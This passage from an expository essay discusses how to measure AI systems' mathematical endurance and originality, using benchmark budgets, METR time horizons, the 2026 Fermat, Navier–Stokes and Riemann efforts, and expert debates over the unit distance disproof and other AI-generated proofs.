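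Epoch avoided Lean in Open Problems partly to keep the ability to solve a problem separate from the ability to formalize the solution. It could separate them in the Erdős benchmark by asking for a prose proof first and giving the model a second budget to formalize it. Specialists would then have to read only the prose proofs that the model failed to formalize.

### Solutions against budget

The costs of Astra's successes give a rough idea of how its score depends on the budget. For each price limit, one can count the share of attempts on each problem that succeeded within it, and add up the shares:

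| Limit per attempt | Average number of problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $700 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because some of the failed attempts stopped before they had spent that much. Even so, Astra's score clearly depends on the spending limit. At $100 it would most likely have scored zero, like the other four models.

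A system can spend more money either by working longer or by starting again, so a curve like this does not measure endurance on its own. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the original FrontierMath, the share of problems solved levelled off below 50 per cent, but only the number of runs varied. A test of endurance would compare the results of spending the same amount in each way. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem for $300. Four separate attempts then have a 34 per cent chance of at least one success. If a single $1,200 attempt does better than that, the system is building on its earlier work by keeping partial results and repairing mistakes. If it does about equally well, the long attempt is worth no more than four fresh starts. If it does worse, the system is probably getting stuck on bad approaches or losing track of what it has done.

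Astra's longest successful attempt, on problem 1, took 84 hours, and its solution to problem 571 took 41. These times may reflect sustained progress, but a system could also spend 80 hours on dead ends and find a short proof in the last four. Reading the transcripts would help show which happened.

Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how the number of problems solved grows with the length and number of attempts. Four $300 attempts on each of the 68 problems would cost at most $81,600, as would one $1,200 attempt on each, so the whole comparison would cost less than Epoch has already spent on Astra. But a handful of successes on each side would not settle which approach solves more problems, so an easier list of unsolved problems would be a better place to start.

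## Long runs, from time horizons to the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

In 2026, several AI projects in mathematics ran for days or weeks and produced more work than anyone could read. They are the best available evidence about endurance, but their length alone proves little, because a long run can be one sustained argument or thousands of short attempts.

### How errors build up

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, a system gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, and nobody checks the steps. If the errors are independent, the whole proof is correct with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A checker that catches and fixes nine errors in ten raises this to about 90 per cent. With the same checker, a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets the system write a proof ten times as long with about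 the same chance of success.

Real errors are not independent. A system might make one error per 100,000 steps in areas it understands and one per 100 in areas it doesn't, with a tenth of its problems in the second group. Its average accuracy would still be about 99.9 per cent per step, but it would get 89 per cent of its 1,000-step proofs right, because nearly all its errors would fall in that tenth of its proofs. Clustering can also do harm if the checker is built on the same model and misses the same errors.

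Proofs can also be repaired. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles worked on it for a year, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would close the gap. Multiplying the probabilities for each step leaves out such repairs, so the 1993 proof would count as a failure.

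Checking each step before starting the next greatly reduces the work needed. In the FrontierMath example, a system with an even chance of getting each of ten steps right needed about 709 complete attempts. If Lean confirms each step first, the system needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. But Lean does not check whether a correct step helps prove the final result. A long project in Lean is therefore more likely to stall on intermediate statements that are false or useless than to end in a wrong proof.

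### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours. They ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

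Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 per cent, so h is the model's time horizon.

A model with a horizon of one hour and a b of 0.86, roughly the steepness METR found, would succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, 36 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12 per cent of ten-hour tasks. A constant error rate per minute would give 87, 25 and 0.1 per cent. One reason for the gentler curve is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty for an AI system, so some long ones are easy.

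The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail, the same saturation problem that FrontierMath had.

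A model with a 14-hour horizon may work for only a fraction of that time. The horizon also doesn't isolate endurance, because it is measured in human time, which combines insight and execution. FrontierMath rated the two separately.

### Timing people on proofs

Measuring a time horizon for proofs would require many theorems of widely varying difficulty whose proofs are not yet public. Testers would have to time mathematicians who had not seen the proofs as they tried to prove the theorems. The testers would also have to count those who gave up, because averaging only the successful times underestimates how long hard theorems take.

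An unsolved problem has no solution time to record. Suppose twenty mathematicians each spend 1,000 hours on a conjecture and fail. If every hour has the same small chance of success, 20,000 hours without a proof suggest that the typical time to a proof is at least about 4,600 hours. They set no upper limit, so the true figure could be 5,000 hours or five million.

The time needed also depends on what other people have already discovered. Wiles used techniques far beyond anything known in 1637, when Fermat wrote down the claim, so measuring from that date would include centuries when those techniques did not exist.

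Even when people have finished a proof, the time they took may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, as it was in First Proof. If human time hardly predicts success, b is close to zero, and a small change in the success rate changes the horizon greatly. With b at 0.1, a system that solves 60 per cent of one-hour problems has a horizon of 58 hours. If it solves 55 per cent, the horizon drops to about 7 hours.

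Formalizing known proofs would suit the method better. The steps are already known, so testers could time several people on the same lemma and expect most of them to finish.

### Three long efforts

The table shows what is public about three of the largest efforts of 2026. The Navier–Stokes figures come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the Fermat figures come from Anthropic. The Riemann dates come from a timeline summarised in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

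| | Fermat (formalization) | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 7–17 August | 1–5 September | 6 October–16 November |
| Duration | 11 days | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | about six weeks |
| Agents | dozens | about 10,000 at once | no figure given |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 130 billion | no figure given |
| Human role | occasional priorities and encouragement | choosing the target, sharing results between groups | an expert working with Claude |

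### Fermat: a known route

The Fermat project comes closest to a pure test of endurance. Claude agents took the overall strategy from a published version of Wiles's argument, but they still had to work it out in 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

Their first attempts failed because, after some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can choose its next task without remembering the whole project. It also describes each statement in plain language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. Much of the endurance therefore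 came from a good external memory, but it is unclear how much because Anthropic did not report a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning in which they catch errors. On day 3, one agent's plan relied on a claim that the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example in which the denominators contain ever higher powers of a prime, and dropped the plan. It also noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true.

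On day 8, an agent misremembered a quantity called a class number as 1. With that value, a standard formula would require the reciprocal of one whole number to equal 5/12, which is impossible. The agent noticed the mismatch and corrected the class number to 2, which works because the formula then uses two reciprocals, and 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

The agents were worse at predicting how long things would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. An agent had also estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof needed a result that the project expected to take months. A time horizon for proofs could not use estimates like these in place of measured times.

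Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic picked moments that seemed important or striking, so readers cannot estimate an error rate from the excerpts. Lean rules out logical errors in the finished proof, but it is unknown how much work the agents wasted on the way.

The human input was small. Peng sent short instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and people wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the one-line goal. But the agents built on earlier human work, including 106 files they adapted from two existing projects.

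### Navier–Stokes: thousands of agents

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's system showed that it can. In its proof, a smooth external force creates a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest. The vortex shrinks and spins faster, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI's staff steered the search at several points. They began with every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and told different groups of agents to prove or disprove the Navier–Stokes statement. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,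 to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

The group that found the proof had received this guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the agents may have produced all of the mathematics. But deciding which result to build on and which problems to abandon is a large part of sustaining a long project.

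OpenAI published the proof, a Lean version and totals for the run. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The totals don't show which agents produced which parts of the proof or how much of the work led nowhere, so readers can't tell whether a few agents developed one idea for most of the 88 hours or the decisive idea appeared near the end.

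### Riemann: an expert and a model

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other agents check its approaches, while people did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for any of those approaches to prove the hypothesis itself.

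The November proof took another route and had much more expert guidance. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right analogue for the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

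The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker processed all 1,468,418 declarations in three minutes and 15 seconds. A proof that took weeks to find can therefore take minutes to check, but understanding it takes much longer. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

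This is strong evidence that a mathematician and an AI system can sustain a very difficult project together, but weaker evidence about Claude's endurance alone, because Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and an unknown amount of later direction.

### Time, tokens and lines

Elapsed time is the easiest measure to report, but it depends heavily on the number of agents and the speed of the hardware. The Fermat run lasted three times as long as the Navier–Stokes run mainly because it used dozens of agents rather than thousands, because it had to write 13 million lines, or both. It is also unclear when a project begins. The timeline for Riemann starts with a related result that OpenAI published on 6 October, but starting with Claude's first attempt in August would make the project at least a month longer.

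Ranking the runs by tokens reverses the order, since the Navier–Stokes run used about 22 times as many as the Fermat run. A token count is a reasonable measure of effort or cost, but not of endurance. It includes dead ends, duplicated work and messages between agents, so a wasteful system scores higher than an efficient one.

Proof length is even less reliable. Alpöge's Lean archive has 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of its files. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and it passed every test. A measure based on lines would have given the original about 230 times as much credit as the compact edition for the same theorems.

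Gaps in the Lean library also add to the length. Wiles could keep his published proof to 129 pages by citing other papers, but the Fermat agents had to write out many of the results he assumed.

### The longest chain

A better measure would count how many steps in a row each depend on the one before. Computer scientists similarly distinguish a program's total work from its span, which is the longest sequence of operations that must run one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which one person does in sequence. If four people add the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, the work is still seven additions but the span is three.

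The Riemann archive has 175,187 files, but the longest chain in which each file imports the next has 203, so most of the archive's size comes from breadth. If every file took equally long to write and the full plan was known in advance, one agent would need 175,187 turns, while a large enough team working in parallel would need 203.

This is only a rough measure, because one file may contain many dependent steps or import another file and barely use it. Chains in a finished proof also leave out the failed approaches that led to it. They can be hard to compare with chains in the mathematics, too. For example, when X is a trillion, Claude's chain of theta lifts has about a million links, but a proof by induction can cover them all without writing out each one.

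Some parts of a chain are much harder than others, and counting them all equally would hide the difference. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes. Once that estimate is in place, well-understood methods finish the proof.

For discovery, researchers could build the graph from a run's logs. Each claim would be a point linked to the earlier claims it used, including any that turned out to be wrong. The longest path from the original problem to the finished proof would show how far the system had followed one line of thought. Prove2Me already records the dependencies between theorems, and OpenAI could try something similar with the 2.7 million messages from its Navier–Stokes run.

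### One long line or many short ones

No chain of dependent reasoning in the Navier–Stokes run can have lasted longer than the run's 88 hours, however the agents shared their results. If 10,000 agents ran the whole time and produced 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 13 million, at an average of 41 per second. A chain written at that speed for all 88 hours would contain one ten-thousandth of the total, and one agent would need about a century to write the total alone.

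Thirteen million tokens is still a very long argument, and the actual chain of reasoning could have been anywhere from a tiny fraction of that length to nearly all of it. A large number of agents can also succeed with little endurance. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same number of agents the same total budget but stop them from communicating. If the agents did equally well, the system was mainly benefiting from repeated attempts. Researchers could also let the agents communicate but replace them every few hours with fresh copies that see only the shared notes. If performance held up, the system's endurance would come from the notes and not from any agent's own memory. The failed first attempts at Fermat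 suggest that good notes matter a great deal.

Problems on the scale of Navier–Stokes are too expensive for this, and one success or failure would show little. Formalizing moderately long theorems would be cheaper, and researchers could measure partial progress by counting how many of the necessary lemmas each version finished.

### Planting errors

None of the measures so far directly tests whether a system notices its own mistakes, which is part of endurance. Researchers could test this by taking a correct proof in progress, changing one lemma so that it is subtly false, and asking the system to continue. In a Lean project, the false lemma would need to be one that has not yet been proved, because Lean would reject an invalid proof at once.

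Suppose the researchers plant a false lemma in each of 40 projects. Half of the projects use the lemma five steps later, and the other half use it 200 steps later. A system that finds 18 of the 20 errors in the first group but only 6 of the 20 in the second is good at checking its recent work but poor at questioning its older work. A system with more endurance would find similar numbers in both groups.

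After finding the error, the system still has to work out which later results depend on the false lemma, repair or replace those, and keep the rest. Researchers could record how many results it discards unnecessarily and how many bad ones it keeps. The agent on day 3 of the Fermat project did this well when it abandoned its method but kept the statement.

The test would also need projects with no planted errors. Otherwise a system that doubted everything could get a perfect detection score, even though it would never finish a real project. Planted errors may be easier or harder for a system to spot than its own. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, models almost never rejected their own claims, so the test should include some errors that the same model made in earlier runs.

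## The unit distance disproof and the dispute over what was new

A system can sustain a long argument without producing any new mathematics, so originality needs separate evidence. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's favourites, and mathematicians then debated the proof's originality in unusual detail. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and a personal assessment by each of the nine mathematicians. They agreed that the proof was correct but differed on how original it was.

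### Erdős's question

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A unit square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid does better. On a grid of whole-number points there are sixteen steps of length √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the numbers in each pair can go in either order and be positive or negative. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives most points sixteen neighbours at distance 1, or about 8n pairs in total. Since 65 is 5 × 13, including another prime to get 5 × 13 × 17 doubles the number of steps to 32. But each new prime also makes the steps longer, so the grid needs many more points for most of them to have all their neighbours.

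Erdős showed that grids of this kind give at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would be below n to that power once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper bound, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

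### The counterexample

The model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged so that at least n^(1 + ε) pairs are at distance one. Its proof gave no value for ε, but Alon and colleagues worked out an example in which ε is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) found a much larger value, which OpenAI (2026) gives as 0.014. Even then, n^1.014 doesn't overtake the 2n pairs of an ordinary grid until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody would have found this counterexample by testing small sets of points.

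The construction starts from Erdős's grid, seen as a set of Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is a step of length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Each further prime that splits adds another choice of factor, which gives more unit steps. Erdős in effect stayed in one number system and used more and more primes.

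The new construction fixes the primes and uses larger and larger number systems, in which the same primes split into more and more factors. The nine mathematicians' version needs only one prime, such as 101:

1. Choose a number system in which it takes 2f fractions to specify a number. The systems in the proof give each number f different pictures as a point in the plane. (The Gaussian integers have f = 1.)
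2. In the chosen system, 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Combining choices from all the pairs produces a huge supply of numbers that have length 1 in every picture.
3. Collect the numbers, with a fixed limit on their denominators, whose f pictures all lie inside a disc of fixed size.
4. Keep only the first picture of each number. These are the points in the plane, and two of them are one unit apart whenever the numbers differ by one of the unit steps.

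Suppose this gives n points, where n is at most A^f, with an average of at least B^f neighbours each. Suppose also that A and B do not depend on f, and that B is greater than 1. The average number of neighbours per point is then at least n^(log B / log A), a fixed power of n. If A were a million and B were 2, there would be roughly n^1.05 neighbouring pairs.

Two effects could make the count too small. Unique factorization fails in most number systems, so only some of the combinations in step 2 correspond to actual numbers. The numbers also tend to spread out as f grows, which leaves fewer of them in the disc. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite towers of number systems in which both losses stay limited, and later researchers had learned to make chosen primes split at every level of the tower.

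The same argument takes 18 pages in the model's version, a few pages in the nine mathematicians' version and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so length doesn't indicate originality. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* calls another AI counterexample, to a question of Alexander Grothendieck, far more interesting, though it took about a thousand lines of Lean.

### Why experts had missed it

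Will Sawin, one of the nine, points out that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is misleading. It fixes one larger number system and lets the points spread out. Every choice of system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The bound improves only when the systems themselves keep growing.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample. He tried varying the number system while keeping its degree (the 2f above) bounded, and made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but that seemed frightening to try because it involved many choices about the primes and the disc, with little intuition to guide them.

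Thomas Bloom lists what a human discoverer would have needed: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith that generalising the grid would work, and enough class field theory to complete the disproof. Few people have all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the nine mathematicians to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

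OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős problems. Arul Shankar read the record of its reasoning and found that it had spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

### Known tools or an original idea

The proof is arguably a recombination, because almost every part of it has a precedent. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to get numbers from the factors of primes. Hendrik Lenstra had used the towers to design codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*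 that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) similarly found that, more broadly, AI systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature.

On the other side, Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. The parts of the proof had been available for years, and a specialist had considered the right direction but did not pursue it. Most human ideas are also combinations, which is why Boden counts combining as a kind of creativity. Larry Guth and Nets Katz were greatly admired for bringing unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry to solve a closely related problem. A critic who gives the model no credit for importing known tools would also have to give less credit to much celebrated human work.

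Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a new idea. The number theory was old, but nobody had used number systems of growing degree to place points in the plane. If a construction missing from the literature counts as a new idea, the model produced one. The construction was also creative, since experts had missed it and it worked. The model did not build a theory, and Bloom notes that the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

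Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer finding by trying many things and getting lucky. His contribution suggests a way to measure the difference. Take the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, write it as k binary digits (bits), and let t be the time the expert then needs. The difficulty is roughly

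2ᵏ + t,

because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible ones. A 10-bit hint replaces a search through 1,024 possibilities, and a 40-bit hint replaces about a trillion.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample rather than a proof. This hint would carry one bit of information if experts thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, and more if they thought it was probably true. If they gave it a 5 per cent chance of being false, the hint would carry log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, by the usual formula from information theory. Later hints would be to generalise the grid and to let the degree grow while the primes stay small. Gowers speculates that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the set for Guth and Katz's proof. Nobody has tried the hints on experts who didn't know the answer.

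### When tracing sources changes the verdict

The assessment of OpenAI's August release changed once specialists looked for sources. One of its ten results was the first non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and reverse, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy (Rényi Institute, 2026). Whether all groups are sofic was a major open question, and OpenAI initially said that the problems in the release had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

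Fournier-Facio's *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) shows that the key step builds on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. This step establishes that a group with a certain rigid, self-repeating structure can be sofic only if finite groups can imitate one of its subgroups. The system then found a group with this structure for which finite groups cannot imitate that subgroup. OpenAI withdrew its "no progress" claim two days after the announcement.

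Fournier-Facio also tested which part of the proof mattered most. He kept the criterion but replaced OpenAI's group with one built from tools he already knew, and the proof still worked. He concluded that the criterion was the main novelty, and that stating it was more novel than proving it. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it, but they might never have thought to state it, because there are countless ways to strengthen that paper's result and most are false or useless.

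Fournier-Facio recalls in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) that the result stunned him until he examined it as he would a human's work. Thom called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". The source search therefore made the proof as a whole look less original, but it also identified a specific part that was new. Kun and Thom used the criterion to build further non-sofic groups within a week. Their follow-up work is useful evidence of novelty, because a trivial rearrangement of their own papers would have given them little to build on. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) extended a different OpenAI construction.

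Even a thorough search of published papers may miss a source. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, Thom has asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions were part of the training data behind the proof. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the relevant work before publication and had accessed no specific user data. Outsiders can't answer Thom's question without inspecting the training data.

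The second dispute concerns OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the announced result. They therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

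The finding affects how much of the construction can be attributed to the system, but not whether the proof is correct. The committee's statement doesn't name the earlier work or estimate how much the proof relies on it, so the size of the new contribution remains unclear.

### Which problems suit language models

*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) finds that the most famous AI results up to early August were nearly all examples or counterexamples, including the unit distance disproof and the non-sofic group. Models had also proved difficult general theorems, but mostly less celebrated ones. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) sorts the advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, though the unit distance disproof belongs to both groups.

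The pattern is hard to state precisely because a result's logical form doesn't settle whether it counts as an example. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this says that a number N exists beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would say he found an example of N. Efim Gluskin's 1981 result about high-dimensional spaces has a very similar logical form, yet everyone regards it as an example because the challenge was to find two spaces that differ greatly. Whether an example is called a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers thinks few experts firmly believed that all groups were sofic, so he calls the non-sofic group an example rather than a counterexample.

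His explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. These strengths help with some ways of looking for examples, such as going through a stock of standard objects or choosing one at random. Other ways require a "nose" for whether an approach is making progress. A search with 12 stages and 10 options at each has a trillion paths, but a mathematician who can discard all but two options at each stage has only 4,096 to explore. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

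One method that Gowers thinks requires judgement is to start proving that an unspecified object works and collect the properties it must have. The unit distance proof has this form, since it sets out conditions for the number systems and then uses known theory to show that suitable ones exist. If the model found the proof in that order, it already had some of the judgement that Gowers found lacking.

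He doesn't think a lasting human advantage is likely. If a model produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, he would be confident that models had reached human level for a much wider class of problems. The cap-set problem is to find how many points one can choose in a certain high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The solution far surpassed the previous bounds with a method unlike anything he had considered, and a flurry of work followed. The model's proof would use a method that seems natural in hindsight but is hard to stumble on.

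The unit distance disproof fits part of this description. It surprised experts, and others quickly built on it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a discussion of the best exponent that opened the day after OpenAI's announcement. But Gowers suspects a few small hints would have been enough to find the disproof. His test also has no fixed scoring rule, since he expects mathematicians to recognise such a proof when they see one. The Riemann proof came three months later and was certainly not a counterexample, though Alpöge had supplied its starting ideas.

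### A procedure for judging novelty

These cases suggest a procedure. The first stage is to break the proof into steps and trace each to the closest earlier work. For the unit distance disproof, Alon and colleagues' account gives roughly this:

| Step | Closest earlier work | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat grid points as numbers in a number system | Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers | Larger systems |
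| Get unit steps from the factors of primes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | Many numbers needed, not just one |
| Find towers of suitable number systems | Golod and Shafarevich | Nothing essential |
| Make chosen primes split throughout the tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | Nothing; they had a stronger result |
| Let the degree grow to place points in the plane | Codes and sphere packings from towers | A new use, and the decisive step |

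Fournier-Facio's replacement test also applies here. If a standard substitute for a step works just as well, that step is probably not what is new.

The second stage is to ask specialists who have not seen the proof whether they would have tried its approach. The testers could show them ten possible approaches, including the model's and several that lead nowhere, and ask which they would spend a month on. This would be better than asking "would you look for a counterexample?", which gives away too much. The testers could then give them Gowers's hints one at a time and record when each specialist finds the route.

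The third stage is to record disagreements instead of averaging them into a single novelty score, such as 6 out of 10, which would hide the individual opinions. For the unit distance disproof, the record would show agreement that the tools were old and their use in this problem was new. It would also show that Wood thought a suitable team could have found the counterexample quickly, while Tsimerman considered the construction intimidating even for someone who knows how it works.

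All this is expensive. If ten specialists each spent a working week on one proof, at $500 a day, they would cost $25,000, over ten times the $2,000 that OpenAI gave as the token cost of its August solutions. Poor writing adds to the work, as it did for the First Proof referees. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that another August proof introduces its crucial step deep in the paper without drawing attention to it. Yuen had to ask whether other experts found the calculations familiar.

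The second stage also has to happen before the result is public, because experts who haven't heard of a famous result soon become hard to find. The proof therefore has to stay secret for a while. The Yang–Mills committee caused considerable controversy by withholding material during its review. It still favours a short, fixed delay, but it released the remaining material without assessing it, pending a discussion among physicists about the policy.

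Hindsight can bias both the tracing and the interviews. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious, and all nine mathematicians had seen the proof before they gave their opinions. Testers could measure this bias by asking two groups of twenty specialists which of the ten approaches they would have chosen, and telling only one group which approach succeeded. If 2 people in the uninformed group choose the successful approach but 11 in the informed group say they would have, hindsight accounts for most of the apparent obviousness.

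Tracing a proof's steps to earlier work can mislead, because someone who knows how the proof ends can look for a precedent for each step and will usually find something similar. A search can also miss the real source and make a borrowed step look new. A useful control would be to trace several admired human proofs in the same way, without telling the tracers which proofs came from AI. If the human proofs had as many precedents, a long list of sources would be weak evidence that an AI proof was unoriginal.

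## Random conjectures and mass-produced results

Studying one proof closely can show what is new in it, but measuring how often AI systems produce something new requires a large set of results and a record of the failures. In October 2026, researchers published results from testing models on 200 randomly chosen conjectures, and OpenAI released results on 372 problems in a single day.

### 200 conjectures from recent papers

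*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenConjecture, a growing collection of conjectures from mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since February 2026. Language models filtered out conjectures that seemed to be settled already, which left 1,924. The team then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, which kept a few papers with many conjectures from dominating the sample. It also made the only conjecture in one paper ten times as likely to be chosen as any particular conjecture in a paper with ten.

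The models had up to three passes at each conjecture:

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

In the first pass, the model received the whole paper and could search the web. The two later passes covered only the unresolved conjectures, and the model received the earlier attempts but had no web access. The median costs per conjecture were $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71, so a conjecture that went through all three passes cost about $3. FrontierMath Erdős allowed a hundred times as much per problem.

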